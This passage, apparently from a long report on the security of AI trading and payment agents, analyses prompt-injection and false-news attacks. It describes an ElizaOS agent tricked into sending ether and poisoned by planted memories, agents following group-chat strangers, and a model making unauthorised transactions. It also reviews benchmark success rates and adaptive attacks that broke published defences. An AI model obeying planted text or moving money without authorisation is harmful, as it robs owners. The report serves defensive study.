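| Transfers to third parties | Everything the agent can send, up to any enforced limit | A bank or card company sometimes can; on a blockchain, usually nobody can | The owner, if they have set up alerts |
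| Permission changes | Everything the new permission gives access to | The owner can restore the setting, but not undo what happened in the meantime | Possibly nobody, until someone uses the permission |
| Public posts and other outgoing messages | No fixed limit: leaked account details, damage to reputation, legal costs | The owner can delete a post, but not the copies | Readers, perhaps before the owner; for a private message, possibly only the recipient |

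At Robinhood, the separate account limits an agent's losses from buying shares to the money deposited there. Roberts reports that users can also limit how much an agent trades at a time, but this does not cap the total. An agent with $5,000 and a limit of $200 per trade can spend the whole account in 25 orders.

A bad order rarely loses all the money it spends, because the owner receives something in return. The loss on a purchase of shares is

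loss = number of shares × (price paid − price at which the owner sells) + trading costs

Suppose a false rumour leads an agent to buy 200 shares at $10 each, and the owner discovers the mistake and sells them at $6. Ignoring trading costs, the owner loses $800 of the $2,000 spent. If the agent had sent the $2,000 to a stranger, the owner would have lost all of it. Options trades can come closer to a total loss, since options often expire worthless, and Finder reports that Robinhood's agents can now trade them.

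Robinhood sends a push notification for every trade and shows the agent's activity in its app. This helps an owner catch a run of bad trades early, but each notification arrives after the trade. Notifications will be less useful with Loops, a planned feature that lets in-app agents repeat a strategy around the clock, including while the owner is asleep. Robinhood said in September that customers had already opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. That figure counts tool uses, including price lookups, although Roberts describes them as transactions.

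Robinhood says its support team can review what a customer asked for and what the agent did, and help resolve disputes. But its terms make the customer responsible for all orders the agent places. It is also unclear how complete this review could be for an external agent, because the conversation takes place on another company's platform and Robinhood says it does not monitor these agents.

### A brokerage order and a blockchain transfer

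When an agent places an order to buy shares, the broker checks that the account has enough money and sends the order to the market. The shares go into the owner's account, so an attacker can profit only indirectly, for example by owning the shares before the agent buys them, and will usually need a brokerage account in somebody's name. US exchanges can cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices, but a trade at the market price generally stands even if the buyer was deceived, which leaves the owner to sell the shares.

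Whoever controls a blockchain wallet has a private key, a secret number that produces a digital signature for each transaction. The network checks that the signature is valid and that the wallet has the funds, then records the transfer. It doesn't check whether or why the owner wanted to pay. Once the network has confirmed the transfer, no bank or broker can reverse it. The owner can sometimes recover the money, for instance if it reaches an exchange that agrees to freeze it, but can't count on this.

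Patlan and colleagues gave an ElizaOS agent a wallet and an account on X, then got it to send 0.001 ether to a stranger by making the request in a reply to one of its posts. They did this first on a test network and then with real money. ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the model so that the model can't leak them, but the transfer still went through because the model only had to call the payment tool, and the program signed the transaction. Marking outside text as untrusted data stopped the attack in this experiment, although false memories that the team planted later got past the same defence.

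One suggested safeguard is an allowlist of approved addresses, which would limit where a deceived agent could send money. However, it is inconvenient for people who often deal with new addresses, and it fails if an attacker can add to the list.

The difference depends more on the agent's tools than on whether the asset is a share or a cryptocurrency. Robinhood's agents can buy and sell crypto, but Finder reports that they cannot transfer, stake or lend it. Their crypto orders therefore resemble other brokerage orders, although crypto prices may fall faster. An agent with its own wallet could send the same coins to anyone.

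Wallets also make permission changes more dangerous. Many crypto services run on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that can hold and move assets. A wallet's owner can sign a permission that lets a contract take tokens later without another signature. If an agent signs one for a malicious contract, the balance may look normal until the contract uses the permission. An owner who watches only for payments would miss the permission while there was still time to cancel it.

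### Where these maps go wrong

The agent's memory is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the broker or the websites the agent reads. An owner who lists only the sources open in today's session will leave out notes saved in memory last month. The owner may also forget that other people can add to those notes, as in the ElizaOS demonstration.

Maps also go out of date when a supplier adds tools. In May, agents on Robinhood's Agentic Trading could trade only shares. Robinhood has since added options and crypto, and its in-app agents can subscribe to social-media data. The early tool list included a notice that more would follow. If an agent loads whatever tools the server offers, it can gain new powers without the customer doing anything. The customer can reduce this risk by allowing only named tools, where the platform supports it, and checking the list again after each update.

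The dangers that arise when a customer connects two services are the hardest to find. Robinhood's virtual credit card for agents is an example. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, an agent uses a separate Banking MCP server to fetch the card's details and view its spending history. The customer sets a spending limit and chooses whether to approve purchases. By default, an agent connected this way cannot see the customer's other Robinhood accounts.

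That separation ends if the customer also connects the agent to the trading server. The agent can then read the customer's balances and order history and also pay shops, which it couldn't do with the trading tools alone. The Banking server does not browse the internet, so the agent needs web access from its platform to find anything to buy. A false product page could then lead the agent to make a payment, and a stranger could use a hidden instruction to try to make it send them the brokerage records. Robinhood controls what each of its servers offers, but only the customer knows which other services the agent can use. The map therefore has to cover everything the agent can read and do, and the customer needs to redo it before connecting anything new.

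## Estimating how often injected instructions work

An owner who has listed an agent's sources and tools knows what could go wrong but not how likely it is. Researchers usually measure this with an attack success rate, but each team defines success itself. Published rates for recent agents range from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same model in the same study, so a rate means little without the details of the test.

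Testers normally put the hostile text where the agent will read it. They assume the first two of the five links in the chain of harm and measure the other three together: whether the model follows the text, whether the agent has tools that can do the harm, and whether anything outside the model stops the call. The result is not the chance that a particular owner will lose money. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's figures. The result also covers only planted instructions, not false information.

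### Reading a reported rate

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the planted text affected what the agent did and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. Where the goal has a concrete effect, the researchers look for evidence of it, such as a sent email, a transaction record or a changed security setting.

Counting only cases where the planted text had an effect excludes the agent's own mistakes, which can be frequent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes workplace tests that use ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions to provoke errors. Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3% in these tests, even with its default rules about asking the user first.

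Many benchmarks use cruder checks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that four of the five benchmarks it compared rely mainly on yes-or-no checks, such as whether the agent made a particular tool call. Such a check could easily miss an attack that only changed the size of an order.

The success rate of injected instructions also depends on the agent's tools and task. An agent without a wallet will score 0% on unauthorised payments even if its model follows every injected instruction. The survey also criticises benchmarks in which the agent's next step depends only on the user's request, not on what it reads while working. A good score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a trading agent that decides what to buy from the day's news would resist injection. Older benchmarks such as AgentDojo, from 2024, also ran mostly in simulated environments,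 without sending real emails or moving real money.

The meaning of a success rate depends on how it counts repeated attempts. Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, the model is very hard to attack. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

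Finally, a reader needs to know whether the attacker could adapt. Some tests replay a fixed set of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence responds and tries again, as a real attacker with something to gain probably would. A low success rate for fixed attacks shows that the agent resists those attacks, but developers may have trained the model on similar ones.

### LivePI: one agent, several ways in

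Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw, the agent with broad access to its user's computer, on a rented server. They gave it a browser, a Gmail account, accounts on WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The researchers owned all the accounts, but the emails and transfers were real. The attacks had five possible goals: emailing out wallet secrets, switching off the firewall, running a stranger's program, forwarding a summary of the user's inbox, and transferring cryptocurrency.

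The team built 169 test cases and gave them to five models. The percentages are attack success rates.

| Where the text was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Files on the computer | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
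| Public tutorial page | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The overall failure rate depends heavily on how many cases the researchers wrote for each channel. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 18 times, or in 10.7% of cases, but 15 of those failures came from group chats, where it failed every time. An owner who kept the agent out of group chats would have seen 3 failures in the remaining 154 cases, or 1.9%.

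The group-chat result stems from how OpenClaw labels messages. When the researchers inspected the software, they found that it labelled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user, but labelled text from web pages and email as tool output. The model therefore received a stranger's request as if the user had sent it, even when the stranger had no permission to message the agent privately. A better model might refuse some of these requests, but the identical score for all five models supports the view that the fault lies largely in the surrounding software.

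Some of the other numbers are imprecise because they come from few trials. The 0% score for the tutorial page doesn't rule out a true success rate of several percent, because at a rate of 6%, all 50 attempts would still fail about one time in twenty. Four successes out of four are compatible with a true rate of about half. The researchers acknowledge that four repository cases are too few for a precise estimate, and that repeated runs would make the uncertainty clearer. The attacks also came from a fixed set of templates, so an attacker who adapted to each model might have succeeded more often.

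### Results from developers and public competitions

Newer models do much better in their developers' tests. OpenAI attacks its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find injections that work. VentureBeat reported the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and *Prompt Injection Robustness* compares that model with Anthropic's later Mythos Preview. The Anthropic figures here are for *computer use*, in which the agent operates a computer through its screen as a person would.

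Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, provides an outside check. It runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. From the competitions held in early 2026, it compiled 1,810 attacks. The attacks cover coding, computer use and other tools, and their goals include data theft and unauthorised payments.

| Model | Attacks | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
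| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's, computer use | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's, computer use | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's, computer use | 1 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's GPT-Red | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's GPT-Red | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's | 15 | 8.5% |

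The results for the two OpenAI models show why outside tests are useful. Astra's failure rate was about 18 times lower than Sol's on GPT-Red's attacks, but only about three times lower on Gray Swan's. Part of the gap arises because Gray Swan's figures allow 15 attempts. But converting them to a rate per attempt, assuming attempts are independent, gives 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, which is still only a 3.5-fold improvement. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so Astra had already been trained on attacks like those in the internal test. The Gray Swan result is probably the better guide to how Astra would handle an outsider's attack, though even that test reused attacks from competitions held months before Astra's release.

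OpenAI also tested how its models respond to messages meant for other agents. During a browsing task, the agent could find a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. The comparison between the two models is more informative, particularly for anyone whose trading agent takes messages from a research agent.

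An earlier public competition, Agent Red Teaming, collected 1.8 million submissions against several leading agents. Zhao and colleagues describe the resulting benchmark as an industry standard. Its organisers keep most of the attacks private, partly to stop developers from tuning their models to pass. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external benchmark run by Gray Swan.

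These results go out of date quickly. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* in November, has a section on prompt injection in agents. An owner should look up the figures for the exact model an agent runs, and check them again whenever the supplier changes the model. Many products switch between models or use a cheaper one for routine steps, and the published rate for a developer's best model doesn't apply to the other models.

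### What repetition does to a small rate

A stranger who can post one comment can usually post a hundred. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *k* the number of attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

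P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

If each attempt succeeds with a small probability *p*, an attacker who makes 1/*p* attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That takes 20 attempts at a rate of 5%, and 500 at a rate of 0.2%. Better training lowers *p*, so the attacker needs more attempts. This is a real obstacle if each attempt costs money or risks exposure, but a minor one if a program can post the comments for free.

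Real attempts are rarely independent, which can make the formula's predictions far too high. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate for a single attempt was 17.8%. At that rate, the formula predicts a 79% chance of at least one success after eight attempts and near-certainty long before 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

The likely reason is that 17.8% is an average over scenarios that differ widely. Suppose that one agent in a hundred falls for a certain text every time and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, and after 100 attempts on each agent, still only 1% of the agents have failed, not the 63% given by the formula. In general, if *p* varies between scenarios, the average chance of resisting all *k* attempts, (1 − *p*)^*k*, is at least as large as the same expression calculated from the average *p*. Using the average therefore overstates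 the chance that a randomly chosen agent will eventually fail.

A published average doesn't show an individual owner whether their agent is vulnerable, and the owner of the one vulnerable agent has a 100% chance of being robbed. The group-chat result in LivePI was an extreme case, because a single configuration fault made one channel fail every time. Testing the actual agent, with its own tools and sources, can reveal a fault that an average doesn't show.

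The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it assumes the hundredth attempt is no more likely to work than the first. An attacker who sees what failed can improve. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of a widely used agent, so the owner of the targeted agent may see only the attempt that works. When attackers learn in these ways, a success rate measured on a fixed set of attacks understates the risk, possibly by a lot.

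The best-known evidence for this is *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Willison, the team tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive attacks, most failed more than 90% of the time, and human attackers in a competition with 500 participants defeated all 12. Today's models and defences are newer, so the 90% figure can't be applied directly to them. But defences with near-zero attack success rates in fixed tests have often failed against determined attackers.

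An injection that works on one agent is also likely to work on others, because many agents run the same model and read the same sources, so many can fail at once. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, apply this to agents that can pass an attack on to each other. They calculate from published injection rates that if ten agents read a channel, one compromised agent could start an outbreak, even with the model that did best in LivePI. At that model's overall rate of 10.7%, each compromised agent would compromise an average of 1.07 of the ten readers, just above the threshold of one at which an outbreak can keep growing. The true figure for a given channel could be far higher or lower, since injections succeeded against the same model 2% of the time in email and every time in group chats.

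### Whether a low rate is low enough

Developers argue that training and several layers of defence can reduce the risk enough to make agents worth deploying. Google says it trains Gemini on hostile examples, uses separate models to detect malicious instructions, and puts further safeguards in the surrounding system. This is meant to make attacks require more resources and push attackers towards methods that are easier to spot. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the company tests the model's resistance. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on."

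Anthropic's browser tests are some of the strongest evidence for this position. *Prompt Injection Robustness* lists attack success rates of 80.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards and 7.4% with them. Attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded in one of 148 scenarios without safeguards and in none with them. For a company with a million users, a reduction of that size could prevent many thefts. If each user encountered ten injection attempts a year, a 5% success rate would mean 500,000 successful attacks, and Astra's 0.21% rate on OpenAI's internal test would mean 21,000.

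Willison's view that a 95% catch rate is a failing grade makes more sense given that attackers choose what they send. A filter that misses one attack in twenty will probably miss the same ones repeatedly, so whoever finds one can reuse it. Even if each miss were pure chance, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through. Nasr and colleagues hoped that tougher testing would eventually lead to reliable defences. Willison did not share their optimism, given how completely the existing defences had failed, and recommended designing agents on the assumption that injection will sometimes work.

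The best current models resist well over 95% of injection attempts. At a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker needs about 330 independent attempts for an even chance of success, compared with 14 at 5%. Attackers are therefore less likely to succeed by repetition alone, but they also choose and improve their attempts. Two defences that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if they fail independently, and a text that fools the model may well look harmless to a filter too. In the computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the attacker's success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a much smaller reduction than in the browser test.

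In LivePI, Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that combined a filter for suspicious text with fixed rules that allowed each tool call, blocked it or sent it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 27.2% to 0%, which looks better than any of the results above. It interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls in a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks. But the team had written seven of the rules for the resources under attack in the benchmark, then tested them on the same attacks, and they caution against reading the result as general protection. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks overturned similar near-zero figures, although an attacker cannot use persuasive wording to override rules in ordinary code, as they can with a model.

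Two kinds of evidence would help settle the dispute. The first is independent testing in which outsiders run adaptive attacks on complete products with their safeguards on, and report the number of attempts and the results for the worst scenarios as well as the average. If success rates stayed near zero in such tests for several generations of attacks, the developers' case would be much stronger. Astra's smaller improvement on Gray Swan's attacks suggests that internal tests cannot replace outside ones. The second is data from real use on how many injection attempts agents encounter, how many succeed and how much harm they cause. Laboratory tests don't measure these, and without such data nobody can say how many attacks would succeed in a year at a rate of 0.21%.

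The answer also depends on what one success can do. Suppose a payment agent faces 100 independent attempts a year and fails 0.21% of the time. The chance of at least one success is about 19%. If one success can empty a €5,000 account, the owner's expected loss is about €950 a year. If code outside the model limits total losses to €100, the expected loss is about €19. When the possible loss is small and capped, the developers' rates may well be good enough. For an agent with unrestricted access to someone's savings, Willison's standard is more sensible, because the owner can decide how much money is within reach but can only guess at the success rate and the number of attempts.

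## Testing whether planted text changes a trade

The success rates in the previous section measure how often agents follow planted instructions. A trading agent can also be misled by false news, because it acts on the news it reads. Several research teams have tested one or both risks by replaying real market data to an agent, planting text in what it reads, and comparing its decisions with those it makes without that text.

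### An experiment with 15 stocks

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) made the most direct comparison, using about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Its main agent was a 130-line program that called GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, once per decision. The model received a stock's recent prices, some technical indicators (figures that traders calculate from past prices), the account's state and a passage of news. It replied with buy, sell or hold, a number of shares, and the prices at which to close the position. It had no tools, so it couldn't look anything up.

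The researchers recorded the agent's decision on each stock with ordinary news, then added a planted item and ran the agent ten times. They counted a run as a successful attack if the action or the number of shares changed at all. In 150 repeat runs without planted text, the decision never changed, so random variation is unlikely to explain the results. In 95% of the successful attacks, the action itself changed, for example from hold to sell.

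They tested 25 fabricated items and 20 injected instructions.

| Planted text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| False report of a specific event | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Claim about the market's mood | 50.7% |
| **All fabricated information** | **61.7%** |
| Instruction claiming authority over the agent | 22.8% |
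| Instruction to abandon its original instructions | 16.9% |
| Instruction to bypass its trading rules | 8.9% |
| Instruction to misuse tools | 6.7% |
| **All injected instructions** | **13.8%** |

Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's purpose. Its operator has told it to trade according to a policy and to treat news as evidence, so a false report fits its task, while an instruction to drop the policy conflicts with it.

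The agent seemed to judge reports by how they sounded. In one test, rewording a false claim without changing its substance cut the claim's success rate from 100% to 0%. The agent did notice which company a report was about, and reports about a different company changed only 7% of its decisions. But it didn't check whether the report was true. The one false report tested alongside ordinary headlines still changed every decision, even with 240 headlines added. None of those headlines contradicted the report, so the test doesn't show how the agent would handle conflicting news about the same company.

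Any change counted as a success, so the 62% could include changes that would not help an attacker. A separate test of 22 false events suggests that most would help. It produced 543 changed decisions in 990 runs, and 87% of the changes went in the direction the false report implied. Most of the rest cancelled a purchase the agent had planned.

The trading style the owner chose also mattered. Across five stocks, false reports changed 70% of the agent's decisions when the style was aggressive and 28% when it was conservative. With the conservative style, false reports changed 70% of decisions about the two stocks the agent would otherwise have bought, but none about the three it would otherwise have left alone.

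### Stronger models and unlabelled news

Wang and Saxena chose GPT-4o-mini, which was already old when the study appeared, because a retail trader who checks many stocks a day would want a fast, cheap model. They also ran five of their strongest items on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks and three runs for each combination. The items changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of GPT-5's.

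The researchers conclude that a reasoning model is not a defence. That is fair for the overall rate, but the results varied with the type of planted text. The two false reports of specific events changed every GPT-4o-mini decision and 93% of GPT-4o's, but only 43% of GPT-5's. They changed none of GPT-5's decisions on the two stocks in which it had no position. However, invented indicators changed 60% of GPT-5's decisions and none of GPT-4o's. Each model made only 15 decisions on the invented indicators, so these differences are imprecise. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the study doesn't cover the strongest models available now.

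In all of these tests, the planted text came at the end of the news under a label marking it as adversarial. A real attacker wouldn't add such a label, so the researchers tried 12 false reports with and without the label on four models, using three stocks. The unlabeled reports appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed.

| Model | Labelled | Blended into the feed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
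| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Testing only with labelled items would have made Claude look immune. The label and the position of the item changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The 12 reports were the ones that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so a typical false post would probably do worse than the 46% to 72% range.

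### What the 14% leaves out

Injected instructions changed an agent's decision about a stock 14% of the time. The agent could do nothing except state that decision, so the result isn't evidence that trading agents mostly resist prompt injection. One of the four kinds of instruction tried to misuse tools the agent didn't have. Without that kind, the rate is 16%.

An attacker who reaches an agent with a wallet wants it to send money to the attacker's address, which doesn't require changing its opinion of a stock. This experiment had no way to record a payment. The ElizaOS demonstrations and the LivePI tests, in which agents controlled real wallets, are much closer to that case. For an owner whose agent can transfer money, that kind of evidence is relevant and the 14% is not.

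The average also combines very different results. Injected instructions never changed the decision for four of the 15 stocks, but changed it more than half the time for two others. The researchers wrote their instructions once, without adapting them to the agent's replies.

The gap between instructions and false news may not hold for other agents either. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of GPT-4.1 agents trading Bitcoin and the shares of four large US companies over the first three months of 2026. The attacker planted text in one tenth of the articles or posts the agents read. False news made the team take the attacker's chosen action on 19% to 22% of the days when it would otherwise have done something else, and injected instructions did so on 24% to 30%. This difference could be due to chance.

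These figures are lower than Wang and Saxena's 62% partly because Na and colleagues counted only moves to the attacker's chosen action. They also planted the false news and the instructions in different places, where different agents read them, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of text. The result is still a reason not to assume that false news is always several times more effective than instructions.

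### Hoaxes before language models

Markets reacted to false reports long before traders used language models. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 had lost an estimated $136 billion in value.

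Each hoax put a false statement, not an instruction, in a channel that traders had reason to trust, and people and conventional trading programs traded on it. Wang and Saxena argue that language-model agents make this weakness worse. A person might be asleep, hesitate over an alarming headline or look for a second source, whereas an agent acts at once.

In a paper published a month earlier, Wang and Saxena replayed these two hoaxes and two more recent ones to three models from 2026. The more recent hoaxes were a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon and a 2022 tweet from an account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly. Each model managed 300 shares and had to reply with a single order. The table shows how often each model sold.

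| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna nearly always held its shares after the AP and Pentagon reports, and almost all of those replies said the news needed confirmation, though Luna had no tool for seeking it. But it sold everything in response to the Emulex release, and it sold in 77% of cases after an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company.

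Gemini's result for the AP tweet depended on a single name. With "Barack Obama" in the text, it sold in 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies identified the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", it sold in 96%. Gemini had apparently memorised the old hoax. Tests that use famous hoaxes can therefore underestimate how often a model would act on a new one.

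### One problem or two

The case for treating false information as a separate problem is that an agent can refuse every planted instruction and still act on a lie, as with the flat listing with the false price. Training and filters aimed at commands would miss a false report that contains no command, so a model could score perfectly on a prompt-injection benchmark and still sell its owner's shares because of an invented arrest.

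A false report of an arrest can have the same wording as a true one. Wang and Saxena therefore argue that a filter that uses only the text can't block more false reports without also blocking about as many true ones of the same kind. The signs of authority that made their false reports effective are also common in real breaking news. A better defence needs information from outside the text, such as a second source, a company filing or the agent's own market data.

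The opposing argument is that both attacks succeed because the agent gives a stranger's text too much authority, whether it follows an instruction or believes a lie. An agent that kept track of sources would read a post as "an unknown account claims this" and would neither obey it nor trade on it without confirmation. Both attacks also reach the agent by the same route, so a limit on order size works equally well against both.

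Fabricated information and instructions are also hard to separate in practice. Wang and Saxena count one-sided evidence as fabricated information, but the items in that category also instruct the agent to base its decision on the selected evidence alone. They also suspect that the instructions to misuse tools, which could not work as intended, sometimes changed a decision because the agent read them as market news.

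The hoaxes show a weakness in the single-problem view. The AP tweet came from the AP's real account, and the Emulex release came through a news wire. Wang and Saxena conclude in their earlier paper that all four hoaxes would probably have passed a check of the source's name alone. Such a check is much more useful against instructions. An agent never needs to take orders from a news site, however reputable, so its operator loses nothing by forbidding it to. But the agent does need to be able to believe the news, or it would have no reason to read it.

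Injected instructions and false news work differently inside the model, but outside it they are largely the same problem, so an owner can use one map of sources and one set of limits for both. The owner still has to test for each separately, because a good result on injected instructions is no evidence about how the agent handles false news.

### From a changed decision to lost money

A changed decision doesn't always lose the owner money. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of trading in six stocks, with $10,000 of the owner's money and $10,000 of borrowed money. A single planted item raised the final balance only slightly on average. When they planted false good news day after day, the agent put about $16,000 into shares each time. This left the owner an average of $1,309 better off than without the attack, mostly because one stock rose sharply. Repeated false bad news left the owner an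 average of $309 worse off.

The attacker controlled what the agent did, but the owner's gains were luck because they depended on the market. The owner also took on more risk to get them. With false good news, the account's largest fall from a peak was on average 7.9 percentage points deeper.

Na and colleagues also found that changed decisions predicted losses poorly. Their most successful attack changed 97% of the decisions it targeted, but the typical change made no difference to the final value of a $100,000 portfolio. For example, an order to sell has no effect if the account holds no shares. False news changed about 21% of decisions and gained the owner an average of $4 per attempt, while injected instructions lost an average of $30.

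Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, measured how a single day's interference affected a trading system's returns over a longer period. The system combined a price forecast with a language model's classification of each headline as good or bad for a company. It traded the shares of ten large US companies, starting with $1 million, and earned 19.2% over 14 months without an attack. In each test, the attacker altered the headlines about one company on one day, in ways a human reader wouldn't see. One kind of alteration stopped the model from recognising the company, and the other made good news look bad. The team tested every combination of company and day for which there was news.

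The study's most prominent result, a loss of 17.7 percentage points of annual return over the whole 14 months, was the worst of thousands of cases. It came from altering the headlines about Tesla on a single day, 28 February 2024. The average loss was 3.7 points for one kind of alteration and 3.2 for the other. Altering Nvidia's headlines on 29 February raised the return by 4.6 points. One day could matter this much because a changed trade left the system with different holdings and cash, which affected its later trades.

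These losses came from FinBERT, an older model specialised in finance. When the team used OpenAI's o3 instead, the alteration that hid the company's name changed the final return by only 0.5 points on average and 2 points at worst. With GPT-5, the average was 2 points and the worst case was 7. FinLLaMA and FinBERT earned the most or nearly the most without an attack but were among the most vulnerable, so an owner who chose a model by its past returns could have picked one of the least secure.

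Rizvani and colleagues also wrote a small program that cleaned each headline before the model read it. The program undid their name-hiding alteration every time, although other versions of the alteration could get past it. Cleaning is possible because ordinary code can detect how the altered text differs from normal text, but a false sentence in plain English has no such difference to detect.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed one October's trading in about 100 Nasdaq stocks. An agent that chose its own tools earned 11.6% with genuine news, 7.8% without a news feed and 5.3% with fake news, so fake news left it worse off than no news. This is weak evidence of the size of the effect, because the test covered only one month and did not include trading costs.

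Yan and colleagues also tested an agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps. It earned 5.8% with the fake news, and its value never fell more than 1% below a peak, while the agent that chose its own tools fell as much as 4.9%. The paper describes the 5.8% as close to the agent's normal return, but its other tests put that return at less than 1% without an attack, so the result doesn't show that the fixed sequence resisted the false news. The fixed-sequence agent did spread its money more widely, with its largest holding averaging 13% of the portfolio, against 41% for the other agent.

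### Attacks that need access to the system

The most dramatic results in this research come from attackers who can do more than post online. Yan and colleagues' largest loss, 61%, came when the attacker falsified the record of what the agent owned. The record showed shares that the agent no longer held, so it kept selling them. Because the account allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price), the agent built up a huge bet against a rising market. The same kind of tampering raised the other agent's return from 7.8% to 9.8% by making it buy more and more of a stock that happened to go up.

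In their test of "prompt injection", the attacker also had inside access and rewrote the agent's own instructions, which cut the agent's return from 7.8% to 0.9%. A stranger who posts on a forum cannot do this directly.

*Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, a study for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, mixes attacks from outside and inside a team of trading agents. The team consists of analysts, researchers, traders and risk managers, and the study reports critical weaknesses in every role in tests on six technology stocks. Na and colleagues use the same roles and attacks but group the attacks by the access they require. False news and injected instructions require only planted web content, while the other three attacks require tampering with the prompt of an agent inside the team. The most successful of those three targeted the risk manager and worked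 on 96% to 99% of the days counted, because that agent had the final say and no other agent checked it.

| Study | Attacks from outside | Attacks from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | False posts and injected instructions | None |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Altered headlines, which require control of the publisher, the news supplier or the connection | None |
| Yan and colleagues | Fake news, though the test replaced the feed for the chosen stocks | Tampering with tools, instructions, memory and account records |
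| Na and colleagues | False news and injected instructions | Tampering with the prompts of three kinds of agent |

An owner whose agent reads public posts should give most weight to the outside attacks that need only a post. Altering headlines requires a dishonest editor or a compromised supplier, which is less likely but still plausible. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 finance professionals, and 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause an AI system to make a bad trade. The inside attacks matter most to owners who run other companies' tools or leave the agent's files where other programs can change them.

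### Whether several agents resist better than one

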